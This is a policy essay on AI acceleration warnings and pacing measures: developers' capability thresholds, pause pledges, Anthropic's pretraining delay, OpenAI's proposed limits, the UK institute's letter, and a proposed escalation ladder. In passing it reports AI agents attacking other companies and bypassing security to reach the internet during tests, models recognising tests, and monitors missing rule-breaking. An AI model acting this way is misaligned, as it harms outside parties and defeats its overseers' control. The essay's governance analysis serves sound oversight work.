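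Anthropic used its policy this way in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3, after testers found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Acting on this possibility was reasonable because the potential harm is so large.

These commitments usually lack the deadline that a linked warning needs. Commercial pressure partly makes up for this, because a company that wants to sell a model has to finish the safeguards first. A minister who dislikes all the prepared options has no such reason to hurry, and neither does a company that keeps the model for its own research, which is the use that matters most for AI acceleration.

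### Thresholds for automated research

The table compares the thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and version 3 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules.

| Developer and level | Threshold | Step it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The same effect as "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Stronger security |
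| OpenAI, Critical | "Fully automated AI R&D", shown by a superhuman research agent or by new model generations arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security at the third of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute |
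| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" at a similar cost | Security at RAND's fourth level |
| Anthropic | "Dramatic acceleration", which the company tests as a sustained doubling of the speed of progress caused by AI | A risk report that sets out the danger and the safeguards |

Most of these steps protect the model from theft. They are useful because someone who stole an automated researcher could start their own AI programme, but they do not slow the research inside the company. Only OpenAI's Critical level calls for a halt, and OpenAI can end that halt by writing a standard and meeting it.

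The thresholds also differ widely. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Google DeepMind's threshold is worded as "substantially", with no number. A government that waits for all three companies to report crossing their thresholds would therefore be waiting for a different event at each company.

OpenAI's fivefold test is also slow. If a generation takes four weeks and the pace has to last three months, the company will have produced about three new generations before it can confirm the result. The other test, whether the company has a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but people would have to agree on what counts as superhuman.

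### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to deal with a Critical model in cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework settled some of what followed in 2026 and left the rest open:

| Date | What OpenAI announced | What the framework had fixed | What OpenAI had to work out |
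|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical, and it has paused work on the model that does not meet new controls | The definition of Critical, and a rule that such a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release | The controls themselves, and which work could go on |
| 1 September | Astra has reached Critical | Who would judge | How long to spend settling the doubt |
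| 3 September | A limited release begins | No release without adequate safeguards | Who gets access, and which requests the public version refuses |

OpenAI had defined the trigger but not most of the response. In April 2025, its framework required it to halt development at the Critical threshold until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI specified them in August, when the model already existed.

A strict reader could argue that all work on Astra should have stopped on 7 August. OpenAI could answer that it had only a doubt at that point, not a finding, and that it did stop the work that fell short. It made the finding 25 days later, when the controls were in place, and the release followed within two days. This may have been a good use of an early and uncertain warning, much as aid agencies in Bangladesh used the ten-day flood forecast to prepare. But a company would also act this way if it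 wanted to delay a disruptive finding until it would cause little disruption. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding which reading is right, because OpenAI judged both the model and the controls.

A better example of a step fixed in advance is a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked another company during a test. Fortune (2026) reports that the system should alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If they cannot resolve the alert in that time, it triggers a pause. An automatic pause with such a short deadline is suitable here because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time but staff can end it at once. Anthropic built a similar system, which blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment and then alerts a person.

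Anthropic also set conditions for ending one of its responses. After its own models broke into outside systems during tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave its pretraining researchers security tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job. Such a condition is harder to evade than an end date, because a team can't meet it just by waiting.

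Many of the year's interruptions followed incidents rather than the crossing of a capability threshold. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model, according to Business Standard, bypassed security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Unauthorised access like this is easier to recognise than a twofold acceleration, so it would make a good trigger. Companies could list such events in their frameworks, along with the pause that would follow and the conditions for ending it, instead of deciding both in the week of the incident.

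### The pause pledge

A threshold is useful only if the company keeps the commitment attached to it, and Anthropic has changed its commitments more than once. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to define Level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached Level 3. When it released Opus 4 under Level 3 protections, it had published high-level capability thresholds for Level 4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not highlight the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

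The larger change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Until then, Anthropic had pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the new version, it no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful developer loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company also said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no single company could easily meet some of the strictest security requirements.

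These are serious reasons, but they were all foreseeable in 2023, and a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close. Anthropic's chief executive supports the coordination argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real". But he also says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the condition in version 3.0 will rarely be met, so the remaining promise will rarely bind.

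Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames AI companies for the race they now give as their excuse. In remarks to Axios repeated in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he says they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. It is hard to prove that the companies are to blame, since legislators might have refused anyway. But voluntary pledges are weak because a company can withdraw one as soon as it hurts its business.

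Voluntary policies can be useful even if companies can break them. If several companies try out a safeguard, legislators can see that it is practical and require it of everyone. On this view, a framework is partly a trial run for a law, and revising it is part of its purpose, but the trial doesn't protect people until the law takes effect.

Version 3.0 replaces the firm pause with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. One goal, set in February 2026, was to develop an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by 1 January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who took part in the company's bug bounties, programmes that pay people for finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated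 system with bounties it ran from April to September. The page keeps the old wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or changed, so readers can check what the company originally promised. The goals commit Anthropic to building protections by a set date, but missing one does not stop it from training the next model.

### Two delays at Anthropic

By the summer, Anthropic was warning that AI's self-improvement could outpace society's ability to manage it. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the company called for leading developers to slow down together but did not pause on its own. On 30 November, it slowed down on its own in two ways.

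First, Amodei announced in the November essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy it, and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

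The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. January is therefore a decision point, though Anthropic will decide for itself what is satisfactory.

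The second measure is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model that "advances the frontier" in research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, people can study how the model behaves, and researchers can use it for security and safety work if the company has cleared it for internal use. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company describes the wait as experimental.

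This is a calendar rule, under which a two-week period begins when training ends, whatever the evaluations find. A rule that depends on a warning would take effect only when some sign crossed a threshold, such as AI leading half of the company's research. The calendar rule avoids most measurement problems, because nobody has to prove that progress is accelerating and a developer gains nothing by making its index look lower. It also applies to harmful models that seem harmless.

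The calendar rule also has weaknesses. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, and a company that keeps updating a model could dispute both. Safety research can also improve capabilities. If staff find something alarming on day 13, the wait alone gives them only one more day.

How much the wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one. A two-week wait sets the company back a little over two days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and more than nine days if it would triple the speed. A fixed wait is therefore useful because it delays research more when the improvement is larger, without anyone having to measure the improvement.

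The 14-day wait also limits how fast each model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, there could be only about 26 generations a year. That is still a very high limit, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. For now, the 14-day wait is mainly useful as practice. Anthropic will learn whether it can keep a model out of capability research and how often its researchers ask for exceptions.

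### OpenAI's intelligence thresholds

On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. They also proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because people may be unable to control a system they cannot understand, even if it wants what they want. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

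OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. At the first threshold, it would decide whether to continue based on monitorability, roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

The three measures announced that day differ in what starts and ends them:

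| Measure | What starts it | What ends it | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | A decision by the company | Enough progress on security and alignment, no earlier than January | Under way |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of training | The date | An experiment |
| OpenAI's thresholds | A model's measured capability | Proof of sufficient safeguards | A proposal |

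A rule like OpenAI's has a clear advantage over a fixed wait because time alone does not satisfy it. If nobody could monitor a developer's models, and solving that problem took two years, the developer would have to stay below the threshold for those two years. Such a rule also gives the developer a commercial reason to work on monitoring.

It is far from usable, however, because the essay gives no perplexity value for the first threshold, provides no test of monitorability and names no judge. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. Perplexity is also an awkward choice because it misses most of the progress from later stages of training, so the limits would have to rely mostly on the "other evaluations".

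### If rivals carry on

These steps burden the company that takes them, and its competitors don't have to follow. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no developer wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. OpenAI describes the same problem in its essay, saying that it paused in September at "a real competitive cost" and that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards.

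Amodei's figures give a rough idea of how much of a company's lead a delay would use up. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead. He says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The same delay would use up an eighth of a 12-month lead and a quarter of a six-month one. A company could accept that once, but probably not after every model.

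Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence against the view that markets make any slowdown impossible, because it covers a single day and the essay contained other news, including that Claude was helping the company replace outside software with its own. AI shares had fallen in September, when the leaders of several companies jointly called for a slowdown.

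Amodei's answer to the problem is a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because talented people and customers prefer the companies that adopt them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those firms then become more interested in that practice. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same promise.

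thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes those promises but doubts that they have survived intact, because companies also have trade secrets to protect and have not given evaluators the full access they described. He adds that a company which stays at the front to pull others towards safety also pulls them towards more powerful AI. The objection is strongest for practices that slow a company down. A rival can copy an evaluator's desk at modest cost, but copying a six-week delay means giving up the advantage that someone else's delay has just handed it.

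### When a company marks its own work

A developer can also technically keep its commitments while judging itself generously, because it writes the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the safeguard is good enough and can change the rule afterwards. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's AI safety law separate from its own scaling policy, and he takes this as a sign that a company will prepare one document for the regulator and another for real use. A company can have innocent reasons for two documents, such as a law that covers different ground, but a regulator who saw only one could be checking the wrong commitments.

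Amodei largely concedes the general point, writing in a passage that thezvi quotes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His essay illustrates this, since Anthropic could end the 14-day experiment at any time without breaking any rule.

Companies could make their commitments harder to escape without waiting for a law. On the day OpenAI first cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it could have an outside evaluator publish what evidence would settle the question and by when. In the Astra case, the evaluator would have published that deadline on 7 August, before anyone knew whether the controls would be ready. Anthropic could announce changes to its waiting period 90 days before they take effect, so it could not shorten the wait for a model it had just trained. Both companies could still break their commitments, but only in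 public, and their rivals could still ignore those commitments.

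## Escalation steps for governments warned of AI acceleration

On 29 November 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its delay and OpenAI proposed its thresholds, the directors of the British government's AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which they believed but were "highly uncertain" about. The Straits Times also quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

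The speed-up could come as early as 2027, according to a summary of the letter by the business magazine Inc. Russia. The institute had studied advanced models for three years and also used data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. AI now plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, although Claude leads only about a quarter of it. At OpenAI, the average researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days' worth of agent work a day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

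Neither figure proves that progress has sped up, and the institute acknowledged that much of its evidence came from the developers' own estimates. It also listed things that might slow AI down, including a shortage of chips or new training data and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

The institute was at least as worried about supervision. The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) gives the letter's figures. About 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, of which people read about 50. In the institute's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra identified 85% of runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them. As a monitor of another model, it missed 19% of known rule-breaking, and 51% once it could read that model's written reasoning.

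These figures suggest using the share of rule-breaking that a company's monitors miss as a trigger, in addition to measures of speed. If the monitors miss half of the rule-breaking they look for, the company's supervision has not kept up with its research, whether progress has doubled in speed or hardly changed.

### What Burnham did with the warning

Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter, and planned to speak to Altman. On 30 November his office published the letter, and he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

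He also proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. According to ITPro, its four principles are that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. In the meantime, Britain will offer the institute's expertise to other countries.

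Set against the four parts of a linked warning, the response looks like this:

| Part | What Britain had on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The institute's own judgement, with no published threshold |
| Options | Draft voluntary standards, due within weeks, and four principles for an international agreement |
| Decision point | The G20 leaders' summit in November 2027 |
| Means | The institute's staff, but no power to make a developer cooperate |

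The draft standards will cover monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. On the same day, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* set out actions developers could take and evidence that would help governments keep track. Most of this is for companies to do. None of the published accounts of the letter mentions a list of steps for the prime minister or a deadline for choosing one. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the summit, but the reports give no earlier date for a decision.

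On these accounts, the letter was closer to a bare alert than to a linked warning. Publishing it still has some value, because Burnham can't later claim that nobody warned him.

The firmest measure ITPro reports is a cyber security bill that would require providers of essential services, such as energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher penalties for those that don't. The bill has a clear trigger and a deadline, and Burnham had good reason to mention it, since an AI-assisted attack had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. But because the bill deals with incidents, it would not require a developer to report that its models were improving five times as fast as before.

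### Testing by permission

Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, and his government already employs many of them. But LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Both statements can be true, because the institute depends on developers to share their models.

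Burnham's party, Labour, promised in its 2024 manifesto to pass binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that a Burnham government should keep that promise. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers in a published letter what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

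The head of a data company told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the government some leverage, but a company that trains its models in America might find it easier to leave the British market than to open its records. Leaving would be harder for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

### American dates

The United States has set firmer dates. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September and met his officials again on 3 December. According to the White House statement from that meeting, quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and to announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of December. They also committed to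 minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

These dates will let outsiders see whether a company is late, but they do not depend on any warning. If an evaluator reported in January that one company's progress had become five times as fast, the announced terms would not require that company to do more.

Jay Clayton, who is director of national intelligence and chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, could take up such a report. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator urged him to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety. His two jobs make him responsible for both the warning and the response, so a report would pass through fewer offices. They also make it harder to keep the forecast independent of policy, because an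 intelligence chief who has defended the administration's approach to AI may not welcome evidence that it is failing.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in asking the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They wanted the government to set the standards because companies decide how far existing commitments go. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely.

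### A waiting period in law

Amodei's November essay proposes a law to slow acceleration itself. Once a developer had trained a much more capable model, the law would bar it from using that model to advance its next frontier models for 60 to 90 days. Safety work could continue, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the cycle of AI building AI from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model.

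Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days. The Greek newspaper article *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Ta Nea, 2026) cites Reuters' comment that the shorter period shows how companies must balance safety against investors' pressure for profitable new models. A law would ease that pressure by making American rivals wait too.

Under the proposal, the wait begins automatically, but someone has to decide to extend it. If the agency is short of staff or can't decide, the wait ends on day 60 and the model starts work on its successor. Medicines usually have the opposite default, since a company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

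Amodei's default is reasonable for a delay that follows every large advance, because otherwise a slow agency could hold up all research. But it is too weak when testers have found a serious fault, and the developer should then have to wait until the agency clears the model.

The law would also need a number for "much more capable". Without one, a developer could build five models, each 15% better than the last, and claim that none was a large advance, although together they doubled capability. Even with a number, the law should compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, rather than with the one before it. Developers already release models in quick succession. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although several related models may amount to only one advance.

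Amodei would also let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, and stop models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to limits on computing power and would have an agency set the thresholds, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he suggests no values for them.

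Under his plan, developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Companies increasingly use their best models in-house for months before release, and may never release some of them, so a law that applied only to released models would not cover the ones doing the research.

### Incident rules and acceleration rules

The main measures differ in what would set them off and in how much legal force they have:

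| Measure | Trigger | Step and decision-maker | Legal power | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's wait | A new model is much more capable | 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next; an agency may extend | Needs an act of Congress | Acceleration |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model passes a threshold without matching safety | An agency blocks training or deployment | Needs an act of Congress | Acceleration, when safety falls behind |
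| White House accord | Fixed dates | Companies hire an auditor and adopt standards | None; companies volunteer | General safety |
| Manchester Compact | None announced | Governments agree principles, including quick incident reports | None yet | Both, in principle |
| British cyber bill | A serious attack | The service provider reports within 24 hours | A law, once Parliament passes it | Incidents |
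| Casar–Sanders bill | AI becomes too powerful for people to control | A permanent ban | Needs an act of Congress | The possible result of acceleration |

Incident rules are easier to write because people can usually recognise an attack. They are less useful against acceleration, which may cause no visible harm until the safeguards are out of date. An incident can still reveal acceleration, for example if agents carry out an attack that nobody thought them capable of, so an incident report should also trigger a new check of the model's abilities.

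Representative Greg Casar, who drafted the ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing development is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts also expect Amodei's plan to miss the most dangerous advances. A ban would avoid repeated arguments about how long to wait, but officials would still have to decide which models people could not control. They would have to decide before anyone built one, using tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

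In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies made a more modest request, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Someone who doubts that AI progress has accelerated could reasonably support this, just as the regional organisation in the invented election could name its police units before deciding whether to send them.

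### An illustrative ladder

None of these measures covers every step from a first sign of acceleration to an international agreement, so the ladder below combines them. Its triggers and time limits are invented. It follows the earlier rule that one sign is enough for a review, but costly steps need two signs from different organisations.

| Step | What sets it off | Who decides, and by when | Authority in Britain | Authority in the United States |
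|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify: outside experts check the developer's data | One sign, such as a company rating its own model as a major aid to AI research | The government's testing body, within 7 days | Missing if the developer refuses | Missing if the developer refuses |
| 2. Convene: senior officials choose the next steps | The same sign | The AI minister in Britain, Clayton in the United States, within 14 days | Exists | Exists |
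| 3. Require disclosure: developers report monthly on internal models and AI's share of research | A second sign from another organisation | The head of government, within 14 days | Missing | No general federal power; state laws require some disclosure |
| 4. Add safeguards: security and monitoring must reach a set standard | Monitors miss more than 10% of rule-breaking in an outside test | The regulator, within 30 days | Missing | Missing; the accord is voluntary |
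| 5. Delay a training run for 60 days | Both signs persist and the developer has not met the standard | The regulator, within 7 days | Missing | Missing |
| 6. Coordinate abroad: governments agree matching rules | Talks start at step 1; the rules take effect with step 5 | Heads of government | Can negotiate, but binding companies needs a law | The same |

Each step also needs a condition for ending it. Verification ends with a published finding, and disclosure can stop after a year in which neither sign persists. The delay ends when an outside evaluator confirms the developer has met the standard, or after 60 days unless the regulator renews the order with written reasons.

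If Britain had adopted these steps on 1 November 2026, METR's 5 November report on the speed-up at Anthropic would have triggered the first two, and ministers would have met by 19 November. The same month, according to ai-monitor, OpenAI for the first time rated a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for AI self-improvement. This would have been the second sign and required a decision on disclosure. The prime minister would then have already had options and a deadline when the institute's letter arrived.

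He would still have lacked the power to use most of them. Britain could have asked for the evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's report, but Anthropic could have refused.

Emergency powers are a poor substitute for a prepared law. In 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, requiring companies to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president could issue a similar order again, but it would be a weak basis for a long-term rule because the next president could cancel it. Requiring companies to report on a run is also a much smaller demand than requiring them to stop it.

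Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. Ministers would struggle to show that this condition is met using a warning that its writers call highly uncertain. The regulations also lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and the delay in step 5 lasts 60 days.

### Starting the slow steps first

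Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the speed of the technology relative to governments keeps her up at night. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. The technology journalist Quinn reported that British ministers cited the same rate for AI's cyber capabilities in an open letter to businesses.

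If a measure doubles every four months, or roughly 122 days, its growth over t days is

growth factor = 2^(t/122)

This gives 8% in 14 days, 41% in 60 days, 67% in 90 days and eightfold in a year.

Officials can use the same formula to work out how early they have to start. Suppose they want a step ready by the time AI can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The 160-hour level is invented, but the times needed for three of the four steps below come from the events of 2026 and the timetable for 2027.

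| Step | Time needed | Growth meanwhile | Latest reading at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meeting of senior officials | 14 days | 8% | 148 hours |
| An outside check as long as METR's at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 55% | 103 hours |
| Company standards, counted from the signing of the White House accord to the January deadline | 124 days | About twofold | 79 hours |
| An international agreement, counted from the institute's letter to the G20 summit | About a year | Eightfold | 20 hours |

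METR put the leading model's time horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026. If it was exactly 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach 20 hours in late June or July and 160 hours in about June 2027. The G20 leaders would then meet five months too late. The actual date could differ by many months, since 16 hours was only a lower limit. Even so, international talks are so slow that officials would need a very good reason to leave them until last, as they would if they followed a ladder ordered only by severity.

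If the doubling time fell to two months, the measure would grow 64-fold in a year. A trigger that leaves enough time for legislation under the current trend would then come too late. This is a reason to set triggers lower than the current trend requires.

Legislation is probably the slowest step that a single government controls, so it has to be passed before the warning that would justify using it. Parliament or Congress could pass a standby law now that allows the government to delay a training run only once two signs appear. In the meantime, officials could write the standard for safeguards and train inspectors. If progress slows, as sceptics expect, the government will have spent some money on inspectors without delaying anyone's research.

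The formula also shows how Amodei's waiting period would affect the pace of growth. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most six generations a year. Six generations, each 41% better than the last, give roughly eightfold growth, the current pace. With a 90-day wait there could be at most four, and each would need to be about 68% better to match that. Training also takes time, so in practice there would be fewer generations.

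So the wait would not slow a developer much below today's rate unless its generations brought only small improvements. It would mainly matter if AI began to produce large advances every few weeks. It is therefore a sensible guard against runaway growth, but governments that think the current pace is already too fast would need something stronger, such as the delay in step 5.

### Objections to fixed steps

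In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside evaluators have much to verify yet. Companies seldom make falsifiable claims about risk, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because training taught it how to pass them. The institute's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra usually recognised a test strengthens her argument.

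Anthropic's figures may be too high as well as too low, because the company could profit from the belief that its AI is improving itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment and was about to sell shares to the public.

These are good reasons not to stop a training run just because one index has crossed a threshold. They are much weaker reasons against taking the first three steps, which use few resources and would give evaluators better data. People are unlikely to agree on a method while most of the evidence stays inside the companies.

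Delay may also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would cure a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. Delaying that cure by 60 days would lead to about 16,000 more deaths. To prevent as many deaths on average, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by about one in 6,000.

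Anyone who puts the whole risk below one in 6,000 would therefore reject the delay even if it worked perfectly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic quoted by LBC, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, so he could accept the delay even if it removed only a small part of the danger. The real loss from Amodei's wait would probably be under 16,000 lives, because scientists could keep using existing models and his rule would still let them use the new one for medicine. But repeated waits could add up to most of a year.

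Trump argues that the United States must keep developing AI so that China doesn't take the lead. If each 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Developers would lose less time than that, since they could keep using older models for research.

Amodei also wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. According to The Business Times, lawmakers are negotiating over whether to include three export bills he supports in a defence bill that has to pass this year. These measures could let American companies wait longer, but they could also make step 6 harder, because the United States is denying chips to the government whose agreement it most needs.

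Another worry is the power these steps would give the state. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. In remarks in Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't address how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep newcomers out.

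Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly addresses the second complaint. The first remains serious, because an agency that can stop a training run could use that power to reward a president's friends. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants the authorities to follow clear procedures. Time limits, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse harder.

Refusing to give officials this power would leave it with the heads of a few companies, whom voters can't remove. A legislature could also require a vote before officials used a standby power for the first time. If the vote took three weeks, a metric that doubles every four months would grow by about 13% in that time, which seems acceptable in exchange for a check on so large a power.
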